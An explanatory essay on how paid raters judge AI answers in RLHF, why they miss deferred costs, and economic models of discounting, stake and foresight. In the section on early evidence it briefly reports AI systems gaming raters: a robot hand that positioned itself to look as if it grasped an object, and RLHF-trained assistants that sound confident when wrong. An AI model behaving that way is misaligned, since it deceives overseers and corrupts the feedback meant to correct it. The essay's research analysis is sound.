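# Raters who never bear the deferred costs they judge

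## How paid raters judge AI answers and who meets the later costs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI assistants on people's judgments of their answers. A language model that has only learned to predict text reproduces what its training text contained, including the false and abusive parts. To steer it, developers pay people to compare answers, train a second model to predict which answer such people will prefer, and adjust the assistant until the second model scores its answers highly. The method is useful for qualities that people can recognise but struggle to define, such as helpfulness.

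Raters, called annotators or labelers in papers in the field, are the people who compare AI answers. Most work for pay, usually on requests that are not their own. They judge each answer minutes after first seeing it, then move on, and any later consequences fall on somebody else. Often that is harmless, since an error such as a wrong capital city is already there when they judge the answer. But some answers do their damage months later. Such a loss is a deferred cost, and the person who bears it is the cost-bearer. A rater can miss a deferred cost because they favor the present, have nothing at stake or cannot foresee it, and the rating looks the same in each case.

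### One comparison from start to finish

In an invented case, a programmer at an online shop asks an assistant for a function that calculates the price of an order after a discount. The assistant produces two answers. Answer A is a complete new function. Answer B reuses a discount routine already in the shop's code and requires the programmer to change one line in another file. Both pass the tests. The rater sees the request, the two answers and the test results, but not the rest of the shop's code. A is easier to read, and the rater picks it.

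Raters usually record such a choice on a scale. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic, which makes Claude, used an eight-point scale without ties in its early work, but still reduced each judgment to a win or loss before training on it. Lambert also points out that the winning answer only has to be preferred to the other, and both can be wrong.

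The reward model turns these wins and losses into scores. Given a prompt and an answer, it produces a single number, r. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, gives the usual link between those numbers and people's choices, a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

If the two answers have the same score, d is 0 and A has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises that chance to 73%, two points to 88%, and three points to 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it.

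Training infers the scores from the recorded choices. Suppose the rater chose A, but the reward model starts out scoring B one point higher. The formula then gives the rater's choice a probability of 27%, and the penalty, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, is 1.31. If the two scores are swapped, the penalty falls to 0.31. Over many comparisons, corrections like this lead the reward model to give higher scores to whatever the winning answers had in common, and it applies that pattern to prompts that no rater has judged. The formula has no term for time, so if A creates work for somebody next spring, that lowers r(A) only insofar as it put raters off A while they were choosing.

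In the last stage, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write this as maximising the expected score plus a further term, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the raters' choices, but anything the raters overlooked is still missing. Such omissions can also be hard to notice. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, complained that reward models received hardly any scrutiny compared with the heavy scrutiny of finished assistants.

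Human comparison is one part of current training. The RLHF Book lists preference training alongside instruction tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the score. Developers also use AI models in place of human raters, and Lambert says the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest assistants is unknown. An automatic check would not have helped the shop, because both functions passed the tests.

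### The raters and their pay

AI companies often reach raters through intermediaries. Lambert describes a smaller contract with a data vendor, worth about $500,000, in which the vendor delivers comparisons every week for six weeks. Mercor, which recruits for AI developers, told CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* that its AI training jobs pay an average of $105 an hour, while generalists get $50. The postings usually do not name the developer, and workers must sign non-disclosure agreements. Pay was lower in Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 data workers in the United States, where the median was $15 an hour. That figure is at best a rough guide to what raters of AI answers earn, because the union has an interest in the matter, it recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, and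 some of them moderate content or rate search results.

Published datasets give a better idea of how long a comparison takes. The 21 raters in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) averaged just under a minute per comparison, excluding pauses of more than 30 seconds. Explaining the judgment aloud took about five times as long. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, trained raters needed between ten seconds and five minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. Comparisons were slowest in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), where the queries were deliberately hard and both answers were long. A simple choice between A and B took 419 seconds there. Even those seven minutes, though reasonable for reading two answers, leave little time to work out what either will lead to.

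Each comparison also usually gets only one rater's judgment. In the MultiPref dataset, two people with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged every comparison, but *ResponseRank* (2025) trains on just one of the four judgments, picked at random, to imitate typical data collection.

For deferred costs, what triggers payment matters more than the amount. Casper and colleagues observed in 2023 that developers often paid raters per example, which gave them a reason to cut corners. More recent accounts describe time limits with a similar effect. In the union's survey, 69% of workers had target times for their tasks, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short. One told Communications Workers of America that spending ten minutes on a five-minute task earned five minutes' pay. In Bianet's news feature *Humans in the machine*, a contractor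 describes a client who cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Some projects pay only after a supervisor approves the work, according to World Journal's *熱門新兼職「給AI打分數」看似輕鬆簡單 教授卻嘆：錢不好賺*. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), a vendor hired 3,603 raters in five countries at hourly rates it had set in advance by education and country.

Each of these arrangements fixes the rater's pay before anyone has seen the answer's later effects. Hourly pay with no limit would remove the reason to hurry, but would still give the rater no share in those effects. That share is the rater's stake, σ, which runs from 0, for a rater who neither feels the later gains and losses nor cares about them, to 1, for a rater who weighs them as fully as their own. Pay settled this early leaves σ near 0 for a rater who thinks only of the money, but σ can be higher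 for a conscientious rater who cares about a stranger's code. The pay also gives raters a strong interest in the opinion of whoever checks their work, and the checker forms that opinion early too.

Raters may not stay long enough for anyone to tell them how the answers they judged turned out. A screenwriter's account in Longreads (2026) covers seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026, and every project ended in abrupt dismissal.

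### After the rating

Eight months after the programmer accepts answer A, the shop changes its discount rule. A colleague updates the old routine without knowing a second one exists, and for a week customers see one price in the basket and another on the invoice. Someone then has to find the copy, work out which of the small differences between the two versions are deliberate, and merge them.

In a second invented case, a user with a steady job has a better-paid offer from a young company and asks whether to take it. One answer is a warm, unhesitating yes with four reasons. The other is that it depends on how many months of money the company has left, with questions for the user to ask the employer. The rater prefers the first because it answers the question. The user resigns to take the offer, and the new company closes seven months later.

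| | The duplicated function | The job offer |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains at once | The programmer, who has working code the same day | The user, who has a clear answer and some relief |
| Who pays later | Whoever maintains the shop's code | The user, and anyone who lives on the user's income |
| What the rater sees | The request, two functions, test results | One message from a stranger, two replies |
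| What stays out of view | The rest of the code and the next change to the discount rule | The company's accounts, the user's savings and the months that follow |

The person who benefits from the function may never meet the person who later has to deal with its problems. In the job case they are the same person, so a user who rated the advice would at least have a reason to think ahead. The job case is also less clear-cut, because a sensible risk can turn out badly, so a bad outcome does not prove that the advice was bad. If the answer was at fault, it was for sounding certain about something nobody had checked.

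Casper and colleagues collected early evidence that makes both mistakes unsurprising. They cite a 2022 study in which people missed security holes that AI coding assistants had introduced. They also note that assistants trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, which can raise their ratings. In their most vivid example, raters watched flat images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself in their line of sight instead of moving towards the object, because the two looked alike on screen. The images lacked the information those raters needed, just as the comparison leaves out the shop's other files, so more care would not have helped them.

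### Extension, evidence and authority

How much it matters that raters don't bear the deferred costs depends on their role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles and argues that developers rarely make clear which one they intend. He focuses on how to choose, instruct and overrule raters, but the distinction also applies to deferred costs.

On the extension model, raters stand in for the designers, who have no time to judge every case. The right rating is the one the designers would have given, so they may overrule a rater whenever they disagree, and it makes sense for them to hire raters who agree with them. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 project at OpenAI, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cut-off in choosing raters. The rater's own stake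 doesn't affect which rating is right. A rater who had once spent a month untangling copied code, and who marked answer A down for that reason, would be wrong if the designers liked A. The maintainer's interests count only if the designers care about them. If the designers do care, they can instruct raters to prefer code that reuses what already exists, though the raters still have to be able to spot the duplication.

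Raters on the evidence model are closer to witnesses. They report on something independent of the designers' opinion, either a fact (is this dosage right?) or a community's view (would people here find this offensive?). Coyne places Anthropic's 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant under this model because the researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter the workers by agreement. Having no stake in the outcome does not in itself weaken a rater's evidence, and courts are often wary of witnesses who have something to gain. It does weaken the evidence when it makes the rater less accurate. A rater with nothing to lose may not bother to ask about the older routine. The rater may also lack the relevant knowledge, since often only the people in the affected position can anticipate how a decision will hurt them, an idea Coyne takes from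 standpoint epistemology.

Hiring more raters is unlikely to fix this. Coyne appeals, with reservations, to Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters are added. But the theorem assumes that voters are right more often than not and make independent errors, and a hundred raters who all lack the same file will tend to make the same mistake.

Under the authority model, the raters' choice carries weight because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, a random or representative sample of the public whose decisions bind the developer even when the developer thinks them mistaken. No single rater has that authority, and the developer must have consented to the arrangement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* partly fits this model, since its raters were told to give their own opinion and not to follow a rubric, but that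 instruction suits a survey of people's preferences equally well. In this role a missing stake is troubling even if the rating turns out to be right, because one group has decided a matter whose costs fall on another. Coyne bases authority on representation and consent, and says nothing that would require a stake. Still, a sample of the public will include many people who may one day change jobs and almost certainly nobody who maintains this particular shop's code, so it represents the second group of cost-bearers poorly, if at all.

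Actual projects blur these roles. InstructGPT's raters had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left them to guess whose standard applied. Coyne suspects that such vagueness explains some of the frequent disagreement between raters. Such instructions also don't say when the answer should be helpful, which matters because Answer A is the more helpful function this afternoon but the less helpful one next spring.

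Coyne advises matching the rater's role to the question. Whether a second copy of the discount rule will create extra work for somebody is a question of fact, so the evidence model fits, and the right rater is one who can tell. The job offer is harder to place because it is partly a question of fact, such as how long the company's money will last, and partly a question of how much risk this user ought to accept. Neither the designers nor a panel of strangers has an obvious claim to decide the second question.

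## Time preference, lack of stake and lack of foresight as separate causes

Impatience, a missing stake or a lack of foresight could each have led the shop's rater to pick answer A, the new function, over answer B, which reused the old discount routine. The cause matters for improving ratings. Paying raters by how the code turns out won't help those who can't see the problem coming, and explaining the problem won't help if they already know about it and would rather have the working function today. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), a review of how people trade the present against the future, traces economists' arguments over motives like these back to 1834.

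### Exponential discounting and present bias

A discount function, D(t), gives the weight that a person attaches to something t periods away, compared with the same thing now. The standard version comes from a five-page article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937:

D(t) = δ^t, where δ = 1 / (1 + ρ)

Here ρ is the discount rate per period. A plan's value is the sum of the well-being in each period multiplied by that period's weight. With δ = 0.99 a month, a loss of 100 in one year's time counts as 89 today, which is a discount rate of about 13% a year. Samuelson himself thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum. Economists adopted the formula anyway, and Frederick and colleagues attribute this largely to its simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest.

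Under this formula, every month of delay removes the same proportion of an event's value. Delaying two events by the same amount therefore never changes which one a person prefers. Someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days will still prefer the $110 after 30 days, when the choice is between $100 now and $110 tomorrow. Economists call such preferences time-consistent.

Many people choose the $110 when both sums are a month away, but the $100 when they can have it now. They also discount short delays at much higher annual rates than long ones. In a 1981 survey by Richard Thaler, the typical respondent wanted $20 in a month, $50 in a year or $100 in ten years instead of $15 now. Those answers imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%.

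The usual way to capture this adds a single number, β:

D(0) = 1, and D(t) = βδ^t for every t above 0

A β below 1 reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate by the same proportion, however long the delay. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.99 a month, a loss of 100 counts in full if it falls today, as 49.5 if it falls next month and as 44 if it falls in a year. Nearly all of the reduction happens in the first month. Even a β of 0.9 produces the reversal over the $100, since tomorrow's $110 then counts as $99. If β is 1, the formula is the same as Samuelson's.

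β is popular, but the evidence for it is mixed. When Frederick and colleagues left out studies with horizons of a year or less, discount rates no longer fell as the horizon grew, which fits a one-off markdown fairly well. But they also describe an experiment by Daniel Read in which discount rates were about equal over three successive eight-month periods. Read's explanation was that people discount more in total when a period is divided into parts. The β used below is a convenient assumption about a person, and its value may differ from one of that person's choices to another.

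### Other reasons to give the future less weight

Frederick and colleagues criticize economists for having used one discount rate to represent many different motives. They use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later consequence, and "time preference" only for wanting well-being sooner rather than later. A person with no time preference could still discount a promised sum because they doubt it will arrive, expect inflation to shrink its value, or expect to be richer by then and need it less.

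Uncertainty may be the most important of these for raters, because the future is nearly always less certain than the present. In a Dutch experiment from 1995, 82% of one group preferred 100 florins immediately to 110 florins in a month. Another group chose between a 50% chance of each, and only 39% preferred the earlier sum. Much of the immediate money's appeal seems to have been its certainty.

The dozens of studies in the review imply annual discount rates from −6% to infinity, and the spread had not narrowed over the years. The review suggests that many choices would imply much lower rates, possibly zero, if researchers removed the effects of everything except time preference.

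Frederick and colleagues' discussion of household appliances comes closest to the rater's situation. A shopper chooses between a cheap model and a more expensive one that uses less energy. From such choices, researchers had calculated discount rates of 17–20% for air conditioners, 102% for gas water heaters and 243% for electric ones. Impatience alone is unlikely to explain why the rate for electric water heaters is more than twice the rate for gas ones. Frederick and colleagues suggest that shoppers may not know about the savings, may not believe in them or may be unable to calculate them, or that the efficient models may have other drawbacks. These shoppers have a full stake in the choice because they pay their own energy bills, but some who look impatient are probably just badly informed.

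AI ratings can be misread in the same way. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Requests involving direct and tangible dangers, such as harm to children, tended to score higher than those involving indirect harms, such as psychological or social harm. This pattern could reflect a preference for the present over the future, or people may simply see psychological harms as milder or less likely. The analysis can't separate these explanations because it did not vary delay while holding the size and probability of a harm fixed. The raters also judged requests, so their scores are weak evidence of how people compare two answers.

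A β or δ estimated from delayed rewards will probably overstate how much people discount deferred costs. Deferred costs are losses, and most studies find that people discount losses less than gains. In many of these studies, a good number of participants would rather take a loss at once than wait for it.

Economists once treated lack of foresight as part of time preference. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk wrote in 1889 that people form an incomplete picture of their future wants, and Irving Fisher later listed foresight among the personal causes of impatience. For raters, it makes more sense to keep the two separate, since a rater who overlooked a cost may care about it as much as anyone once told about it.

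A more philosophical objection to separating time preference from stake comes from Derek Parfit, who argued that a person's distant future self shares fewer of their present hopes and plans, and so is in some ways like another person. On that view, a shop owner who gives little weight to next year's trouble has a reduced stake in it. Frederick and colleagues found only one study that tested for such a link in behavior, which was Frederick's own. In it, people's discount rates were unrelated to how similar they felt to themselves five years earlier or later. A slow loss of connection would also be an odd explanation for a drop in weight that happens between today and next month.

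### How stake enters the choice

Suppose A brings an immediate gain of b compared with B, and may bring a cost of C after a delay of t. The rater believes that the cost will arrive with probability p. With σ for the rater's stake, the value of choosing A over B is

V = σ(b − βδ^t·p·C)

The rater picks A if V is positive and B if it is negative. Time preference affects V through β and δ, and foresight affects it through p, which may be far from the true probability.

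Because σ multiplies both terms, it cannot change the sign of V. If a rater with a stake of 0.05 and an owner with a stake of 1 believe the same things about A and are equally patient, they will pick the same answer, though the rater will care a twentieth as much. Never bearing the later consequences does not by itself make raters favor the present, because they don't get the immediate benefit of using the discount function either. The choice becomes arbitrary only when σ is exactly 0.

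β, δ^t and p, on the other hand, appear only as a product. An owner who believes the risk is 0.2 and has a β of 0.5 gives the later cost the same weight as a patient owner who believes the risk is 0.1. However often the two of them rate this pair without investigating, nobody could tell from their ratings which was which.

A missing stake does its damage through effort. Finding out whether A has a flaw takes work, and the rater bears all of that work whatever the value of σ. Call its cost c, and suppose that the check always gives the right result. For a rater who would otherwise pick A, checking only helps when it turns up a flaw and changes the choice. The gain from checking is then

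σ·p·(βδ^t·C − b)

and the rater checks if this is larger than c. Now σ matters, because it shrinks the gain and leaves the cost alone. Present bias also does more harm here than in a plain choice, since the effort comes today and the trouble it would prevent comes much later. If the expression in brackets is negative, the rater would pick A even knowing about the flaw, and the check is worth nothing to them.

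### The shop's case in numbers

In a variant of the shop example, the rater can open the rest of the code. The duplicate discount routine is harmless if nothing else uses the old one, but if other parts of the shop still do, customers will see two different prices when the discount rule changes in twelve months. Suppose the immediate gain from A is 10 and the later loss is 40, in arbitrary units. δ is 0.99 a month, the chance that A has the flaw is 0.2, and the time and tedium of checking count as a loss of 3.

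Discounted at 0.99 a month for twelve months, a weight of 0.886, the flaw counts as a loss of 35.5 today. Without a check, A is worth 10 minus a fifth of 35.5, or 2.9, so it looks slightly better than B. But if the flaw is there, picking A means a loss of 25.5. A check avoids that loss one time in five, so it gains 5.1, which is more than the 3 it takes to check. An owner with a full stake and no present bias therefore checks, and switches to B if the old routine is still in use.

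A paid rater with a stake of 0.05 gains about 0.25 from the same check. The check still costs 3, so the rater skips it and picks A, which looked better at first sight.

An owner with β = 0.5 has a stake in the shop, but she counts the flaw as a loss of only 17.7 today. Taking A with the flaw would leave her 7.7 worse off on balance, and a fifth of that is 1.5, so she doesn't check either. She gives the same rating as the paid rater, even though she will have to sort out the prices next year.

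An owner with full stake and full patience can make the same choice if she underestimates the risk. If she thinks the chance of the flaw is 0.05 when it is really 0.2, she estimates that checking gains only 1.3 and skips the check. With the other numbers fixed, a patient owner skips the check whenever she puts the chance below about 0.12.

The cost of the check, c, matters as much as anything else in the example. A target time raises c if the rater isn't paid for the minutes beyond it. If a developer paid for that time and made the rest of the code easy to search, c might fall below 0.25, and even the rater with a stake of 0.05 would check.

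### Three ways to tell them apart

The simplest test is to tell everyone, free of charge, that A has the flaw, in a case where it really does. A is then worth −1.3 to the paid rater and −7.7 to the owner with β = 0.5, so both switch to B, as does the owner who underestimated the risk. But an owner with β = 0.25 still knowingly picks A, because she values the later trouble at 8.9, which is less than the gain of 10. Anyone with a β below about 0.28 would do the same.

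Showing people the flaw is a better test than offering to tell them about it. Frederick and colleagues describe a model in which present-biased people sometimes decline free information because they fear it will tempt them to abandon a plan they want to keep. Experiments that show raters the outcome of an answer come close to this test, though outcomes also depend partly on luck.

Another test is to ask people today whether they would do the check next month, on a function that the shop will start using next month, with the trouble coming a year after that. Every part of the decision is then in the future, so β discounts the effort, the gain and the later cost equally and cancels out. The owner with β = 0.5 compares a gain of 2.5 with a cost of 1.5 and plans to check. The paid rater still has a twelfth of the reason needed to check, whether the check is today or next month.

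When next month arrives, the owner faces the same choice again, 1.5 against 3, and she will skip the check unless she has committed herself in advance. Whether she commits depends on how well she predicts her own behavior. Frederick and colleagues report a study of executive-education students at MIT who could choose their own deadlines for three short papers, with a penalty for every day late. They could have made all three due at the end of the semester, yet many chose earlier deadlines. Some present-biased owners would presumably let a colleague book the check for them.

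Moving the decision detects present bias but not ordinary impatience. An owner with no present bias (β = 1) who discounts the future by more than about 60% a year also skips the check. She wouldn't plan one for next month either, because delaying the check and the trouble equally doesn't change her choice. Her choice does change if the trouble is due in one month instead of twelve.

The last test raises the stake. The paid rater checks once σ is above about 0.59, because the gain of 5.1 multiplied by σ then exceeds 3. Giving the rater half of the eventual loss wouldn't be enough, though a tenth would be if checking cost only 0.5. The owners already have a stake of 1. The owner with β = 0.5 would need a stake of nearly 2 before she checked, which is outside the range. Causes can also combine, so raising the stake to 1 wouldn't make a rater with a tiny stake and a β of 0.5 check.

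| | Checks today | When told of the flaw | Asked to plan a check for next month | With a stake above 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid rater, stake 0.05 | No | Picks B | Declines | Checks |
| Owner, β = 0.5 | No | Picks B | Plans to check | Already at 1, does not check |
| Owner, β = 0.25 | No | Keeps A | Plans to check if she expects to act on the result | Already at 1, does not check |
| Owner who puts the risk at 0.05 | No | Picks B | Declines | Already at 1, does not check |

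We can identify lack of foresight by ruling out the other two causes. The owner who puts the risk at 0.05 switches as soon as somebody tells her about it, but neither a later date nor a full stake makes her look for it. The very impatient owner with β = 1 can show the same pattern, so it would be sensible to ask people directly how likely they think the trouble is. Preference data rarely includes their estimates, because the usual record is only a prompt, two answers and a choice.

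### Ratings with no settled preference behind them

So far every rater has had a definite view of A and B, even if a badly informed one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't express any preference. They borrow two ideas from survey research. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to cooperate. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever catches their attention.

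They first looked at PRISM, a dataset in which people talk to AI models and score the replies. They found 44 cases where one person had scored the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart on different occasions, with gaps of up to 90 points. They classed 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, including one rater's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello". They classed another 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which someone could find balanced one day and evasive the next. They attributed four of the remaining five to confusion about the task and the other to a real opinion that hadn't settled.

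Those percentages describe only ratings that the researchers selected because they clashed, so they don't mean that 57% of all ratings are empty. It is also unclear how often ratings clash. In the paper's main analysis, 20% of near-identical pairs in PRISM were inconsistent, but a robustness check on a far larger pool of pairs gives about 55%. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of whether anyone could have a real preference about a given reply, and they accept that others might sort borderline cases differently.

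Li and colleagues collected harm ratings and compared those for similar requests that were worded differently. Three pairs of requests seemed to them to ask for the same thing. In 17% of the 281 comparisons on those pairs, the same rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help with defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and at 0 in another.

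Ratings without a preference behind them harm the reward model differently from skipped checks. Suppose 100 raters know about the flaw in A, and 40 of them toss a coin while 60 pick B. B wins by 80 to 20, which the reward model turns into a lead of about 1.4 points. The coin tosses shrink B's lead but don't reverse it. Now suppose 60 raters skip the check and pick A, while 40 check and pick B. A wins, and adding more raters in the same proportions wouldn't change that. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that errors that lean the same way can survive even if raters err independently.

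Ghafouri and colleagues think that inconsistency also biases ratings in one direction. In the harm ratings, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests 13.2 points lower on average. They also report that filtering out the inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests, but that figure looks too high. In simulated panels of five, 17 of the 150 verdicts changed when only the more consistent raters took part, and 11 changed when only the less consistent ones did. The reported figure seems to combine these two results, since they total 28 verdicts, or about 18.7%. If so, filtering out the inconsistent raters alone would change about 11%.

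The measure of inconsistency may also have misclassified some careful raters. Raters counted as inconsistent if their scores varied a lot within one topic, compared with their scores on a random mix of requests. But Li and colleagues had deliberately included requests that ranged from harmless to plainly dangerous. A careful rater who gave the mild ones low scores and the dangerous ones high scores would also show a lot of variation within a topic, and would have a lower average than someone who marked everything as harmful.

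Contradictory scores could also come from carelessness, since a rater with no stake has little reason to be careful. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they depend on the content and the wording. This is some evidence against carelessness, but passing an attention check takes much less effort than weighing an answer properly. Raising the stake would be a better test. Raters who had been saving effort should become more consistent, but extra effort wouldn't help a rater who has no view on "Hi there!" The analysis used existing ratings, so it could not vary the stake.

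This problem seems to affect the example of the young company's job offer more than the discount function. A rater could judge the warm, confident advice to accept by its kindness, its clarity or how well it fits the user's savings, and may never have considered which matters most. An experiment couldn't measure a stable p or β for such a rater, because none exists.

### Where the model breaks down

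The claim that σ cancels out depends on the rater getting nothing from an answer except through its effects on other people. Raters do get something else. They have to read the text, and an answer that is clear or funny is more pleasant to read than one that is neither. They also want the approval of whoever checks their work. These rewards go to the rater in full, and they come soon. With g for whatever the rater personally gains by picking A, the value becomes

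V = σ(b − βδ^t·p·C) + g

Let g be 2. For an owner who knows about the flaw, A is worth −25.5, so an extra 2 doesn't change the choice. For the paid rater, the extra 2 raises A's value from −1.3 to 0.7, so the rater picks A despite knowing that it will cause trouble. A missing stake can therefore shift the choice towards the present after all, by leaving small private rewards to decide it. Revealing the flaw would not distinguish this rater from someone with strong present bias, because both would pick A. A small increase in stake would distinguish them, because the rater switches to B once σ passes 0.08, while the owner with β = 0.25 keeps A even at a stake of 1.

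A supervisor who likes tidy, self-contained code makes g larger, but one who marks raters down for missing a duplicate gives them a reason to look for it. This works only for problems that the supervisor can see at the time.

A single σ also assumes that the rater cares equally about everyone involved, but in the shop's case the rater sees only the programmer's message. If the rater weights the programmer's interests at 0.05 and the maintainer's at 0.01, A's benefit counts as 0.5 and its known flaw as 0.35, so A wins without any time preference. That can't happen with the job offer, because both effects fall on the user. The formula also assumes that the rater has some β to apply to a stranger's future. Whether that is true is an empirical question about how people choose for others.

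Checks are also rarely perfect. If looking through the code reveals the flaw only half the time, the patient owner's gain falls from 5.1 to about 2.5, and even she stops checking. In the original version of the case, the rater couldn't open the other files, so only more information could have helped, whatever the rater's stake or planning.

People may also misjudge how bad a later cost will feel. Frederick and colleagues discuss projection bias, the tendency to underestimate how much one's own tastes and feelings will change. A user who is excited about a job offer may correctly put the chance of losing the job at one in three and still underestimate how much they will mind being out of work. Their estimate of C in the formula is then too small even though p is right, so asking people for probabilities wouldn't reveal the error.

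Finally, a rater's numbers may change during a shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that long exposure to stressful or distressing work could change which answers raters reward, and that raters who work under the same conditions could drift in the same direction. They have proposed tests of this but not yet run them. A tired rater might find that the same check takes more effort at five in the afternoon than at nine in the morning, and the usual dataset would show no sign of this except, at best, a timestamp.

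## How patient people are when they choose for someone else

A rater who knows that an answer will cause trouble next year still has to decide how much next year matters to a stranger. If people are less patient for strangers than for themselves, paid ratings will favor the present even when raters can see every deferred cost. Economists and psychologists have studied this through proxy choices, in which one person decides when another will receive money or do dull work. None of the participants in these studies rated AI answers, and the results conflict on whether people become more or less patient when they choose for others.

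### Scheduling dull work

Deferred maintenance is mostly tedious work that somebody has to do later. De Oliveira and Jacobson (2020) studied choices about such work in *(Im)patience by Proxy*. They recruited 220 people at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who came in pairs of friends and agreed to return six weeks later. The work was copying passages about the administration of Oregon's highways, and the software rejected any copy with a misplaced comma.

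Each participant started with 60 minutes of copying to do that day and could postpone as much of it as they liked. The exchange rate varied over ten choices. At a rate of 1, each minute postponed became one minute of copying six weeks later, and at a rate of 4 it became four. Participants made these ten choices for themselves and ten more for another person, their friend or an anonymous stranger. A random draw then determined which of the twenty choices everyone in the session had to carry out. Pay was the same whatever they chose, and everyone had to come back for the second session to collect most of it, so they couldn't escape the work by postponing it.

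At a rate of 1, people gave themselves about 39 of the 60 minutes straight away, apparently to get most of the work out of the way. They gave other people slightly less, but still most of it, straight away. Averaged over all ten rates, they scheduled 2.1 fewer minutes today for the other person than for themselves. The gap was 2.8 minutes for strangers and 1.4 for friends, though the figure for friends could be chance, and so could the difference between the two. At rates from 1.25 to 3, people gave strangers three or four fewer minutes today than they gave themselves. At a rate of 2, sparing a stranger three minutes today gives them six extra minutes of work in six weeks.

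De Oliveira thinks the choosers meant well but misjudged how patient the recipients were. Asked afterwards, 34% of participants rated their friend as less patient than themselves and 22% as more patient. To test this, she ran a second version in which choosers first saw how patient the recipient claimed to be, on a five-point scale from "very patient" to "very impatient". The gap for friends fell from 1.35 minutes to roughly zero. For strangers it fell only slightly, from 2.83 minutes to 2.51, and the answers varied so much that the 2.51-minute gap could be due to chance.

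This supports the explanation less than it first appears to. The fall in the gap for friends is not statistically significant (p = 0.211). Choosers also made little use of what they read, since the recipient's answer did not predict the schedule they chose for that recipient. People's answers did not reliably predict the schedules they chose for themselves, either. Perhaps seeing the answer just made choosers think about their friend for a moment. The two versions also ran about eighteen months apart, with different people. In the groups choosing for a friend, 28% of people in the first version had taken part in an economics experiment before, compared with 48% in the second. Any of these differences could have affected the result.

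### Putting a price on a stranger's wait

In *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) raise a different concern about proxy choices. A participant who doesn't care about the recipient, a stranger, has no reason to choose carefully, because the choice doesn't affect their own payoff. The researchers therefore measured the recipient's payments against the participant's own money. They recruited 300 adults in the United States online and excluded 33 who had repeatedly picked plainly worse options, which left 267. Payments arrived the same day, in 7 days or in 14 days.

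The experiment first measured each participant's own patience. The median participant was indifferent between $16.50 today and $19.75 in a week. The experiment then multiplied both sums by 1.5 and offered them to a stranger, so for this participant the stranger's payments were $24.75 today or about $29.60 in a week. For each of those payments, the participant indicated how much money today, for themselves, would be equally attractive. A participant who values both payments at $8 is exactly as patient for the stranger as for themselves. One who values the immediate payment at $8 but the delayed one at only $7 is less patient for the stranger.

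Agranov and her co-authors say their participants had "skin in the game" because they gave up money so that a stranger could have some. The phrase can mislead anyone thinking about raters, because the participants did not wait for the stranger's payment or suffer if it came late. The method therefore measures how much a chooser will pay, given whatever concern for the stranger they already have, without raising their stake, σ, in what happens later.

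Comparing each participant's two answers shows no consistent difference in patience. With a delay of 7 days, 42% were equally patient for themselves and the stranger, 33% were more patient for the stranger and 24% were more patient for themselves. With 14 days, the shares were 43%, 28% and 29%. Only the imbalance at 7 days, towards more patience for the stranger, was significant.

Agranov and colleagues fitted a formula to all the answers together and estimated a daily discount factor of about 0.98 for participants' own money and 0.95 for a stranger's. At those rates, a payment delayed by 14 days keeps about 75% of its value when it goes to the participant and about 49% when it goes to the stranger.

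A minority with large gaps in one direction can make an average like this differ even if most people treat both payments alike, but that can't fully explain the result. When the researchers fitted the formula to each person separately, about 41% came out as less patient for the stranger, well above the 24% and 29% in the direct comparison. Some of this difference probably comes from the formula. It assumes exponential discounting and a particular curve for the value of money, and it has no separate term for how much a participant cares about the stranger, so that affects the estimates of its other terms. The direct comparison is a safer guide because it doesn't need these assumptions. Both payments go to the same stranger, so any general reluctance to give affects both.

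Agranov and colleagues reported the same data in the January 2026 version, whose abstract called greater impatience for others the "modal outcome", or most common one. The table in that version shows that the largest group was equally impatient for themselves and for others. The April abstract instead says that participants were more impatient for others "on average", which fits the 0.98 and 0.95, but the April introduction still calls greater impatience for others the most common pattern.

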